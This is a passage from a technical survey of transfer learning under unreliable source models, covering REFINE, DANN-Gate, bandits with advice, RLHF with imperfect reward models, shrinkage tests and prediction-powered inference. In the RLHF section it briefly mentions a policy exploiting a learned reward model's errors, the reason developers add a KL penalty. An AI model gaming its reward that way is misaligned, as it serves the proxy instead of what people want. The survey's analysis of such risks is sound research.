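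The theorem assumes a smooth residual, but only the faster rate with a good source needs that assumption. Rough source features can make the residual rough, and then the theorem as stated no longer applies. The target-only rate plus p/n still holds for any bounded source features, provided f* itself has smoothness m and the encoder is large enough for it. The proof compares the fitted network with the best network of the same form, and that comparison can use a network with v = 0, whose encoder learns f* directly. Offset transfer has no such protection against a rough source.

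Xu and colleagues also compare the worst-case errors of REFINE, learning from scratch and linear probing over all target functions within a given distance of some weighted sum of the source features. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, REFINE's worst-case error is no larger than the lower of the other two. However, a lower worst-case error does not guarantee a lower error on a particular target. Suppose there were only two target functions, and learning from scratch had errors of 0.010 and 0.002 on them while REFINE had an error of 0.009 on both. REFINE would have the lower worst-case error, but its error on the second function would be more than four times that of learning from scratch.

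Another result does compare the methods on a single target function, but it includes an added error that vanishes at an unspecified rate as the data grow. When the error of learning from scratch also vanishes, the result shows only that REFINE's error does too, perhaps more slowly.

All these results assume that training finds the minimum of the training error. Even then, a small sample may not be enough to identify the right network. Suppose the truth is y = x, and the learner fits vs + ux, where s is an irrelevant source feature. The only training example has x = 1, s = 3 and y = 1. Gradient descent from zero stops at v = 0.3 and u = 0.1, which fits the example perfectly but relies mostly on the source feature. At x = 1 and s = −3, the learner predicts −0.8 instead of 1, whereas a learner without the source feature would have found u = 1. In the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained classifiers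 with 30 passes of stochastic gradient descent, so the theorem, which assumes squared loss and an exact minimum, does not apply to them.

Xu and colleagues' guarantee seems to be the first for a neural network that learns jointly from frozen features and the raw input, without the source data. They describe their work more broadly as, to their knowledge, the first theory to ensure protection against negative transfer. That claim is too broad, because earlier work had already given such protection in other settings. In 2023, Fan and colleagues proved that their classifier falls back to the target-only rate, up to logarithmic factors, however bad the source is. Lin and Reimherr bounded the extra error from averaging over candidates that include a target-only model. Xu and colleagues themselves call SAFEW, an earlier method for combining several learners, theoretically sound.

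### Tests on images, text and tables

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Xu and colleagues pretrained a large convolutional network on 10,000 images, trained each transfer method on 4,000 target images and tested it on 10,000 others. In the stress tests, they corrupted only the pretraining data.

The REFINE paper describes its no-transfer baseline inconsistently, once as reusing the pretrained features without adaptation and elsewhere as training from scratch. The experiments support the second description. As a share of the pretrained network's parameter count, the baseline trains 4.68 per cent, linear probing trains 0.20 per cent and REFINE trains 4.88 per cent, the sum of the other two. The baseline is therefore REFINE's small encoder network without the source features. Its accuracy also stays near 56 per cent however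 badly the pretraining data are corrupted, which would be impossible if it relied on features learned from those data. It is therefore a suitable baseline for measuring negative transfer.

LoRA fine-tunes a pretrained network through small, restricted changes to its weights. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were as follows:

| Source | From scratch | Linear probing | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
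| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels flipped | 56.0 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels flipped | 56.6 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes confused and images noisy | 56.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal class sizes | 56.4 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100, not corrupted | 56.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |

With 80 per cent of the labels flipped, the source features ruined linear probing and LoRA, but REFINE did as well as training from scratch. With 40 per cent flipped, the features were still useful, and REFINE gained about 10 points over training from scratch. Linear probing gained nearly as much.

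REFINE clearly failed in the last row. It scored 2.2 points lower than the same network without the source, and the reported spread of each average was only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Oddly, an intact source did harm when a badly corrupted one did not. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that the CIFAR-100 features predicted the training labels well enough for the network to rely on them, which left the encoder with less to learn, but did not carry over as well to new images.

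In the other six transfers between different datasets, REFINE beat the baseline by 0.3 to 8.0 points. The largest gain was between two collections of handwritten digits, with only 100 labelled target images. The baseline's accuracy on that transfer had a spread of 8.8 points, and 30 passes over 100 images is very little training for a network that starts from random weights. He and colleagues found that a baseline can look worse than it is when its training stops at the usual time for fine-tuning, and short training may also explain some of REFINE's gains.

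REFINE also did worse than training from scratch when the network was a transformer, scoring 14.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on confused classes, compared with 16.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues also tested two network sizes on four tabular datasets with 80 per cent of the source labels flipped. REFINE was less accurate than target-only learning in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but they don't support the paper's statement that REFINE consistently improves on the target data alone. REFINE did limit the damage, since adding the noisy source data directly to the training set lowered accuracy by up to 19 points.

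REFINE can also gain less from a useful source than a simpler method. In another CIFAR-10 test with transformers and a mismatched source, it scored 44.9 per cent, barely above the 44.4 per cent from training from scratch, while LoRA scored 47.7 per cent. REFINE keeps the source features frozen, so it can't improve them as LoRA can.

The design extends easily to several source models. Xu and colleagues trained eight networks, each on a separate set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and tested transfer with half of the labels corrupted. A classifier on the combined features of all eight scored 48.2 per cent, slightly below the 49.3 per cent for a network trained from scratch, while REFINE scored 52.5 per cent. All of this evidence is from the group that proposed the method, so an independent test with longer training from scratch would be useful.

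### A source that lacks part of the input

Xu and colleagues also applied REFINE to cells from a human lymph node, where the task is to predict which anatomical region each cell belongs to. Their source was scGPT, a large model pretrained on the gene activity of cells separated from their tissue. Its pretraining data did not include the cells' locations, which matter a great deal for this task.

They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that are found. The results with 1,000 labelled cells were as follows.

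| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Linear probing and adapter | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Graph network trained from scratch | about 0.47 |
| REFINE | about 0.52 |

With 3,000 labelled cells, REFINE's score rose above 0.70.

The low scores in the first row are weak evidence that scGPT's features are misleading. The formula in the talk shows that REFINE's encoder receives both gene activity and position, while the linear probe and the adapter use only scGPT's features. Much of their shortfall probably comes from the missing positions. The graph network does use position, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.52 is a better measure of what scGPT contributes. The gain is modest, but it shows a practical advantage of the design, which lets a learner add a new kind of input without retraining the source model.

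### Filtering the source instead

Other methods try to remove harmful source knowledge rather than let the network bypass it. Wang and colleagues proposed DANN-Gate, the variant of their domain-adversarial network that gives less weight to source examples unlike the target ones.

The method trains a discriminator to predict whether an image-label pair comes from the source or the target. If the discriminator gives a source pair a probability D of coming from the target, the pair gets the weight D/(1 − D) in training. A pair equally likely to come from either has D = 0.5 and a weight of 1, while one with D = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. With a perfect discriminator, this weight is the ratio of the pair's probability in the target to its probability in the source. Because the discriminator takes both the image and the label as input, it can detect concept shift, but only if it is trained on enough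 labelled target examples.

The results reflect this need for labels. Wang and colleagues gave each Amazon product picture a 90 per cent chance of being distorted and, separately, a 90 per cent chance of receiving a random label. With labels on 30 per cent of the target training images, the gate reduced the negative transfer gap from 28.4 points to −0.9. With labels on 10 per cent, it reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 1.6, so a little negative transfer remained.

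They also compared the gate with an oracle that knew which source examples they had corrupted and left them out. With 10 per cent of the target labels and a corruption rate of 70 per cent, the gate reached 58.7 per cent accuracy and the oracle 58.5. At a corruption rate of 30 per cent, the gate reached 60.7 and the oracle 85.4. The gate therefore prevented most of the harm but missed much of the benefit of the good examples.

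DANN-Gate has no guarantee, and it needs the labelled source data. When Xu and colleagues flipped 80 per cent of the source labels, it scored 20.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.6 per cent for training from scratch. The gate had performed much better under heavy corruption in the original experiments, so the low score may come from how Xu and colleagues adapted it to their setting.

A learner with only the pretrained model can filter its features instead. *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with a penalty called Batch Spectral Shrinkage. During fine-tuning, the method collects the features of a small batch of images, 48 in the paper's experiments, into a matrix. It computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary along different directions, and penalizes the square of the smallest one. Chen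 and colleagues chose this target because fine-tuning on more data shrank the small singular values even without a penalty. They inferred that the corresponding directions transfer poorly.

The penalty helped most when labels were scarce. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, it raised accuracy from 36.8 to 40.6 per cent with 15 per cent of the training images, and from 87.2 to 87.6 per cent with all of them. But these gains are over ordinary fine-tuning from the same pretrained network. Chen and colleagues' main example of negative transfer also compares two ways of fine-tuning. L2-SP did worse than weight decay on indoor scenes, though Li and colleagues had found the opposite with a larger network. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019) liked the experiments but asked what "transfer" meant in "negative transfer".

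The experiments don't compare spectral shrinkage with training from scratch, so they can't show that it prevents a bad source from doing harm. The penalty also doesn't provide a fallback, because it acts on the weakest direction in the features whether or not that direction is the harmful one. If a misleading pretrained feature varies strongly across the target images, it contributes to a large singular value, which the penalty doesn't shrink.

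## What if the source is an imperfect reward model?

In the problems so far, the target examples did not depend on the source model's predictions. Some learners instead choose what to try next and see results only for what they tried. A bad source can then do more harm by steering the learner away from the evidence that would correct it. This happens in language-model training, where developers can reuse existing reward models, which score a model's responses, without knowing how well those scores match what people want.

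### Advice that hides its own errors

Suppose a learner repeatedly picks one of two slot machines, which researchers call arms, and sees only the payout of the arm it picked. The first arm pays 0.6 on average and the second 0.5. A source model is right about the second but puts the first at 0.3. A learner that trusts the source always picks the second arm, where the payouts match the source's estimate, so it never discovers that it is losing 0.1 per round on average. Its regret, the total loss relative to always picking the first arm, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

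Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, prevent this by reserving a share λ of the rounds for ordinary exploration. With A arms and T rounds, regret without advice is of order √(AT). If the source doesn't underestimate the best arm and rates every other arm below the best arm's true value, their method reduces this to √(λAT), up to logarithmic factors. If the source is arbitrarily bad, the bound is √(AT/λ). With 100 arms, a million rounds and λ = 0.01, these bounds are 1,000 with good advice, 10,000 with none and 100,000 with bad advice. A smaller λ increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. Golowich and Moitra prove a similar trade-off for problems in which each action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

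Huang and He (2023), in *Robust Knowledge Transfer in Tiered RL*, prove that without some assumption about the source, no learner can guarantee both that its regret stops growing when the source is exactly right and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when the source is wrong. To stop its regret from growing, the learner has to give up on the second arm after a finite number of tries. In a different target task, where that arm pays 0.9, those tries could by chance make it look as if it pays 0.5, and the learner would never return to it.

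They solve this by assuming that the best value in the source task is at least about as high as the best value in the target. Then, if the first arm yields 0.6, as the source predicts, no other arm can yield much more, so the learner can safely stop looking. Adding a constant to every source reward would guarantee this condition, but it could also make accurate source predictions inaccurate.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

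*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a two-part process. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses more often. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the choices in advance, while in online RLHF the learner can obtain new ones as it improves. Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the true reward. Under this model, people prefer the better response 73 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 99 per cent of the time when they differ by 4.6.

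The language model is a policy π, which gives each response a to a prompt s a probability π(a|s). A policy that simply maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The policy then maximises

J(π) = E[r(s, a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. The best policy has the closed form

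π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) e^(r(s, a)/β).

Like the squared penalties on coefficients, this one pulls the learner towards an earlier model, but it measures distance between response probabilities.

### Why the penalty makes value a guide to coverage

In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider an online learner with W source reward models of unknown quality. Each reward model implies a source policy, the one that would be best if that model were right. The learner can use these policies to choose which responses to show people.

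The most informative policy is one that often produces the responses that π* favours. Huang and colleagues measure this by the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(a|s)/π(a|s) over responses from π*. It is 1 if the two policies are identical and very large if π rarely produces a response that π* often gives. The learner can't compute it without knowing π*, but it can estimate a policy's value J(π) from people's choices. Substituting the closed form into J gives

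J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*),

so a policy with almost the best value must also have almost the same response probabilities as π*. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, this leads to the bound

coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ (J(π*) − J(π))/β,

where κ is close to e^(2R/β) when that number is large.

Without the penalty, we can infer little about a policy's coverage from its value. In the paper's example, one arm has reward R and the others have R − 2ε. Always picking one of the others loses only 2ε per round but gives no information about the best arm. The following table shows a version with a penalty and two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0.9. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and the source model swaps the two rewards.

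| Penalty β | Best policy's probability of the better response | Value lost by the source policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.100 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.046 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.005 | 1.01 |

The penalty improves coverage partly by lowering the standard, since with β = 0.1 even the best policy under the penalty gives the worse response 27 per cent of the time. The bound can also be extremely loose. With β = 0.1, it is 5.3 if R equals the true difference between the rewards, 0.1, but about 220 million if the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

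### Transfer Policy Optimization

Huang and colleagues build on this result with Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), which divides the rounds into blocks and follows these steps in each block.

1. For a share α of the rounds, it runs an ordinary online method that ignores the sources.
2. Before each of the other rounds, it fits a reward function to all of people's choices so far and uses it to estimate the value of every source policy. It adds a bonus to each estimate, which shrinks as 1/√N_w, where N_w is the number of times it has used that source.
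3. It distils another policy from all the data collected so far, using an offline method that guards against the least favourable reward function that fits the data well. It gives this policy a deliberately low value estimate.
4. It follows whichever policy has the highest estimate.

In every round, the chosen policy generates one response, the reference policy generates another, and a person picks the better one. A bad source can therefore affect which responses people see but not how they judge them. After the last round, the learner derives its final policy from all the data.

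The estimates for the sources are optimistic so that the learner tries each source often enough to find a good one. If an estimate is too high, using that source corrects it. This correction doesn't work for the distilled policy, which changes every round. But its estimate is a lower bound and the source estimates are upper bounds, so the learner switches to the distilled policy only when, with high probability, it is at least as good as every source. After that, the sources' errors, which don't shrink, no longer limit the learner, and the distilled policy keeps improving.

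### What the regret bound allows

Let Δ_w be the value lost by source policy w relative to π*, let Δ_min be the smallest of these losses, and let C measure the complexity of the class of policies. Without constants, logarithms and factors that depend on R, the regret after t rounds is at most

√(αCt) + Σ min(Δ_min, ι_τ) + min( √((1 − α)Wt), Σ 1/Δ_w ),

where the first sum runs over the transfer rounds τ and the second over the sources that are not perfect. The first term comes from ordinary online learning and the last from finding the best source. In the middle term, the learner loses the smaller of Δ_min and ι_τ, the error of the distilled policy. This error is the smaller of √C/α and the coverage coefficient of all the policies used so far, divided by √τ.

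Until round W²/Δ_min², the transfer rounds contribute regret of at most order W√t, compared with √(Ct) for learning without sources. This stage lasts 1,600 rounds with four sources and Δ_min = 0.1. Afterwards, the transfer rounds contribute at most order √(Ct)/α, so a learner with bad sources can have up to 1/α times the regret of one that never had them. Much later, as the coverage coefficient approaches 1, this contribution falls to order √t, whatever the complexity of the class.

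For example, suppose C = 100, W = 4, α = 0.1 and t = 10,000, and coverage hasn't improved yet. The bound without sources is 1,000. With TPO it is about 515 if the best source loses 0.001 per round, and about 4,800 if every source loses 0.5. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that bad sources would do this much harm, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Huang and colleagues suggest α = e^(−R/β), which makes the regret of order √T in the long run. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this devotes only 45 rounds in a million to ordinary online learning, and the possible loss factor 1/α is about 22,000. (They also recommend a larger α when one of the sources is likely to be good, which seems to be backwards, since a larger α means using the sources less.)

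The long run can take a very large number of rounds. For a policy distilled from an online learner's data, the coverage argument requires at least about κ²/β² rounds, even before allowing for the complexity of the class. With the same R and β, that is more than 10¹⁹ comparisons. The exponential factor behind this number, e^(4R/β), is small only if β is not much smaller than R, although Huang and colleagues describe it as small.

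Later work has also improved the baseline. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner without source models can achieve regret of order log T. Each round, it uses the policy that would be best if its current reward estimate were correct. This works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's, so the learner never stops trying any response.

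For large T, target-only learning therefore has a better proven rate than TPO. Sources could still help early on, because the greedy bound contains the same factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

### Summaries of news articles

TPO is too slow for training language models, so Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version that ranks sources by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a source's responses to the learner's. They trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. A reward model distilled from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stood in for human judges. The four sources were

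- ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary
- BERTScore, which compares meaning with the same summary
- the probability that T5-base, with 250 million parameters, gives to a response
- the same probability from T5-large, with 770 million.

Training took three iterations with 10,000 articles each. For each article, the learner wrote 36 summaries. The selected source ranked 32 of them, and its top four joined the remaining four. The simulated judge scored these eight, and the learner trained on the best and the worst. To favour ordinary learning, the method assigned the learner's own summaries a win rate of 55 per cent, so a source had to be clearly better to be chosen.

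After the third iteration, the three ways of training on the chosen pairs had the following win rates, in per cent, where 50 is a tie.

| Training method | Against no transfer | Against ROUGE alone | Against T5-large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 55.3 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.5 | 50.3 ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 53.8 ± 2.9 | 49.2 ± 1.1 |

Transfer gave a modest but consistent advantage over the same training without sources. ROUGE was the worst of the four sources and T5-large was the best. The method did about as well as a learner that used T5-large throughout. With DPO, it did slightly worse than that learner in the first two iterations and better in the third. By then the method's own learner had surpassed its sources, and the method had mostly gone back to using that learner's summaries.

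The experiment is a weak test of protection against a bad source, because none of the sources was clearly harmful. Huang and colleagues didn't directly compare ROUGE alone with no transfer. With IPO, the method's lead over no transfer was larger than its lead over ROUGE alone, which suggests that even ROUGE, the worst source, helped. The XPO results suggest the opposite but are too uncertain to settle the question.

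The sources could also do little damage, since they could only choose among the learner's own summaries. Summaries written by T5-base and T5-large worked less well, probably because the learner was unlikely to produce anything similar. ROUGE and BERTScore had the additional advantage of using a human-written summary of every training article, which the baseline without transfer did not use.

Win rates are also an imperfect substitute for coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy that rarely wins against a nearly optimal one must have poor coverage, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee good coverage. In the example with two responses and β = 0.1, a policy that always gives the better response wins slightly more often than it loses against π*. Its coverage coefficient is still infinite, because it never gives the other response, which π* gives 27 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues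 acknowledge this gap but still favour policies with high win rates, since these probably cover high-reward responses well.

The benefit of a source should now be measured against more efficient online learning. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) trained Gemma language models with a reward model that tracks its own uncertainty and helps choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this online method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding an imperfect reward model to such a learner would still save labels.

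### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee for TPO requires the learner's policy class to contain π*. If it doesn't, the distilled policy can get only as close to π* as the class allows, however much data the learner has. The source policies don't have to belong to this class, so the final policy could even be worse than a source the learner had been following.

People's choices must also come from a single reward function. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, so there is no true value by which to rank the sources. The theory of Wu and colleagues covers preferences like these but does not include source models. Huang and colleagues leave transfer in this setting to future work.

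A wide range of rewards weakens the guarantee even when the model is correct. The full bound on TPO's regret contains a factor of e^(2R), which comes from estimating rewards from choices. If 99 per cent of people prefer one response to another, R is at least 4.6 and this factor is at least about 9,800. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an online algorithm without this exponential dependence, but the algorithm doesn't use source models. For TPO, R = 4.6 and β = 0.1 would make the suggested α about 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic training run would include any ordinary online learning.

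The coverage result depends on a penalty that some developers no longer use. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training that succeeded without it, including work on reasoning with rule-based rewards. It also argues that the penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but doesn't correct the reward. TPO corrects the reward using new human choices, but without the penalty, a source policy's value would no longer indicate whether using that policy leads to informative choices.

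Finally, TPO assumes that the preferences stay the same and that the labels follow them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption about labels. The learner gets one label per round from each of M imperfect sources, which can be annotators or reward models. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over K rounds, and the differences may change over time. The paper's method has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms, and no method can have a better worst-case rate. Treating the labels as correct can lead to regret of order ω√K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, ω√K is 2,000, while √(K/M) + ω is 70.

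This guarantee is useful only if the sources' errors become rarer or smaller over time. A fixed reward model whose probabilities are off by 0.05 in every comparison gives ω = 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000, so the bound grows as fast as the number of rounds. The learner can't fall back on target-only learning, because its only labels come from the imperfect sources.

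## What does protection against an unknown source error cost?

A fallback loses some accuracy because the learner has to judge the source model with the same labelled examples that were too few to learn from alone. If there are enough examples to measure the source's error precisely, there are usually enough to learn without the source. With fewer examples, the learner sometimes rejects a good source or trusts a bad one. The resulting loss is easiest to calculate when estimating a single mean.

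### Testing a single guess

Suppose again that a learner has n observations of a target quantity with variance s², and a guess from a source model that misses the true mean by D. It keeps the guess unless the sample mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors away, which is the usual test at the 5 per cent level. Let b be the source error in standard errors, so b = D√n/s. For normal data, the expected squared error of this rule, divided by that of the sample mean, is

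b² P(|Z + b| ≤ 1.96) + E[ Z² 1{|Z + b| > 1.96} ],

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term comes from the samples in which the learner keeps the guess, and the second from those in which it uses the sample mean. The table compares this rule with two ways of averaging the guess and the sample mean.

| Source error in standard errors | Test, then transfer | Estimated weight | Best weight, if D were known |
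|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.96 |

The test works well when the source is exact and does almost no harm when the source is far off. In between, it can more than double the error. When the source is off by two standard errors, the learner still keeps the guess in 48 per cent of samples, and in those samples its squared error is four times the sample mean's average squared error. The rule starts to do harm when the source is off by about 0.84 standard errors, well before the test is likely to detect the discrepancy.

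More data shift this weak spot to smaller source errors but do not remove it. With s = 1, two standard errors are 0.4 at 25 observations and 0.02 at 10,000. So the learner eventually recovers from any fixed source error, but at every sample size some source error more than doubles its risk.

The third column uses the shrinkage formula for the best weight, but replaces the unknown D² with the observed squared distance between the guess and the sample mean. This weight never moves the estimate more than half a standard error from the sample mean, so the root-mean-square error is at most 1.5 standard errors and the squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the sample mean. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) proves the same limit for combining an unbiased estimate with an independent one of unknown bias. In the mean problem, the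 squared error is at worst only about 1.25 times that of the sample mean, so the gradual weight is much safer than the test, though it gains less from an exact source.

### The lowest possible price

A rule for estimating a single mean cannot do better than the target-only estimate with good sources unless it does worse with some bad ones. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) explain in *Adapting to Misspecification* that this is because the target-only estimate is admissible, so any rule with a lower error for some values of the source's bias must have a higher error for others. The learner's choice of rule determines which values have the higher error.

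Armstrong and colleagues measure the loss against an oracle, the best rule for a known upper limit on the size of the bias. They look for the rule whose error exceeds the oracle's by the smallest percentage in the worst case. Their main example has two estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout. The first is 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. The second, which corresponds to the source, is 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09, but it may be biased if newspapers have different effects in different places.

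In this example, the best possible rule has an error up to 44 per cent above the oracle's. Soft thresholding, a much simpler rule, has an error up to 46 per cent above the oracle's. Like the L1 penalty for a single mean, it moves the first, more robust estimate a fixed distance towards the source, stopping at the source if that is nearer. Here the distance is 0.64 standard errors of the difference between the two estimates.

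Here too, the usual test at 1.96 standard errors does worse than soft thresholding in the middle range. Its error can be 87 per cent above that of the robust estimate alone, compared with 25 per cent for soft thresholding. The paper gives 75 per cent for the test, but its own formula supports the higher figure. If the source has no bias, both rules cut the error by roughly 40 per cent. When the source is very wrong, the test does no worse than the robust estimate alone, whereas soft thresholding stays 25 per cent worse however obvious the bias becomes.

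With the actual data, the two estimates differed by 1.75 standard errors, which was below the test's threshold. The test therefore kept the estimate of 0.24, calculated by assuming the source was unbiased. Soft thresholding gave 0.36.

A more precise source widens the gap between the learner's error and the oracle's, because the oracle gains more by trusting the source. If combining the estimates would cut the variance to 2 per cent of its target-only value, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues fit to their results gives a soft threshold of about 1.39. A learner using that threshold would have 2.9 times the target-only error if the source were badly biased. Armstrong and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case error in such problems, and find that a limit of 50 per cent above the target-only error still allows large gains from a good source.

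A learner that estimates several means at once can use guesses of unknown accuracy without increasing its total expected squared error. Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that, for three or more normal means with the same known noise variance, moving the sample means a suitable distance towards any fixed guesses lowers this error. If d is the vector of differences between the p sample means and the guesses, and v is the variance of each sample mean, their rule multiplies d by 1 − (p − 2)v/‖d‖² and adds the result to the guesses. With ten means and exact guesses, it cuts the total expected squared error by 80 per cent. The estimates of some individual means can still get worse, so the rule doesn't protect someone who cares about only one of them.

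### Correcting predictions with a few labels

Unlabelled inputs can also reduce what a learner gives up for protection. Suppose an astronomer wants to know what share of galaxies are spiral and has a pretrained image classifier, a few labelled photographs and very many unlabelled ones. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) propose the following estimate of an average output.

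1. Average the model's predictions over the N unlabelled inputs.
2. Average the model's errors, f(X) − Y, over the n labelled examples.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

This is offset transfer with a single constant as the correction. The estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, provided the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution and the model was fitted to other data. A model whose predictions are all too high by 5 does no harm, because the second step measures that error exactly.

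Errors that vary from case to case do add noise. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f(X) − Y)/n + Var(f(X))/N,

compared with Var(Y)/n for the average of the labels alone. With many unlabelled inputs, the method therefore does harm when the model's errors vary more than the outputs themselves.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the predictions a weight λ. The estimate becomes

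average label + λ (average prediction on unlabelled inputs − average prediction on labelled inputs).

With λ = 0 the learner ignores the model, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(Y, f(X)) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f(X))).

At this weight, the variance is a fraction r²/(1 + n/N) lower than with the labels alone, where r is the correlation between predictions and outputs. One of the paper's simulations draws outputs with variance 1 and adds noise to them to make predictions. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the variances relative to labels alone would be as follows.

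| Standard deviation of the added noise | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

With the best weight λ, even the very noisy predictions in the last row give a modest gain, but the learner has to estimate λ from the labelled examples. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that the error in this estimate becomes negligible as the samples grow, so with large samples the method is at least as accurate as using the labels alone. In their abstract, they omit the large-sample condition and write that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals".

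Experiments with PPI++ mostly support the method. On 1,596 satellite observations of deforestation, the original method did worse than using labels alone when few unlabelled observations remained, while PPI++ did better than both. But the guarantee is a large-sample result, so it offers little assurance when labels are scarce, which is when it matters most.

### How many labels PPI++ needs

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what happens with few labels. They assume unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the only difficulty is estimating the covariance between predictions and outputs. For Gaussian data, the variance of PPI++ relative to labels alone is

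1 + (1 − (n − 2)r²)/(n − 1).

PPI++ therefore helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2) in size. This threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102.

The learner can't reliably tell from its labels whether the correlation is high enough. When the true correlation is near zero, a sample correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is almost the same as the threshold. Mani and colleagues say that users can't choose between methods with their formulas unless they assume something about the quality of the predictions. In their illustration with yes-or-no labels, PPI++ was best over the whole range of plausible prediction quality when there were 50 labels, but no method was best over that whole range when there were 20.

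The possible loss from PPI++ is small. With 27 labels, it raises the variance by only 4 per cent if the predictions are useless, and lowers it by 20 per cent if their correlation with the labels is 0.5. PPI++ risks much less than the test for a single mean because it does not rely on the model's average prediction being correct. A poor choice of λ mainly adds noise, whereas wrongly keeping a source guess adds the guess's whole error.

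The ordinary version uses each label twice, once to estimate λ and once to estimate the mean, which makes it slightly biased outside the Gaussian case. Cross-fitting avoids this bias by splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose λ for the other, and averaging the two results. The Gaussian threshold then rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), so lowering it to 0.2 takes 54 labels instead of 27. For any distribution, predictions unrelated to the outputs multiply the variance of the cross-fitted version by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 25 per cent with 10 labels and 2 per cent with 102.

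On real data, the method needed more labels than the Gaussian formulas give. Mani and colleagues tested it on protein data, using predictions based on AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. These predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The ordinary version began to beat using labels alone at about 10 labels, compared with 4 from the formula, and the cross-fitted version at about 20, compared with 8. With noise added to the predictions, the method needed more labels, but every set of predictions that had some correlation with the true labels helped once there were enough labels.

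The ordinary version also understated the uncertainty. Its variance is usually estimated as the estimated variance for labels alone minus a squared quantity, so its interval is narrower than the one from labels alone even when the predictions have made the estimate less accurate. With 20 labels and the original AlphaFold predictions, these intervals contained the true mean in only 87 per cent of runs, less often than intervals from the cross-fitted version or from labels alone. The ordinary version still usually had the lower squared error in these experiments, so a user who only wants a point estimate may prefer it. Cross-fitting is probably the better choice for reporting an interval.

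Part of this was known long before PPI++. Mani and colleagues credit the Gaussian variance factor to Lavenberg and Welch, who published it in 1981 in work on computer simulation. They also cite a 2026 paper by Mozer, who points out that survey statisticians already had both estimators under other names. The new result is the exact variance for non-Gaussian data.

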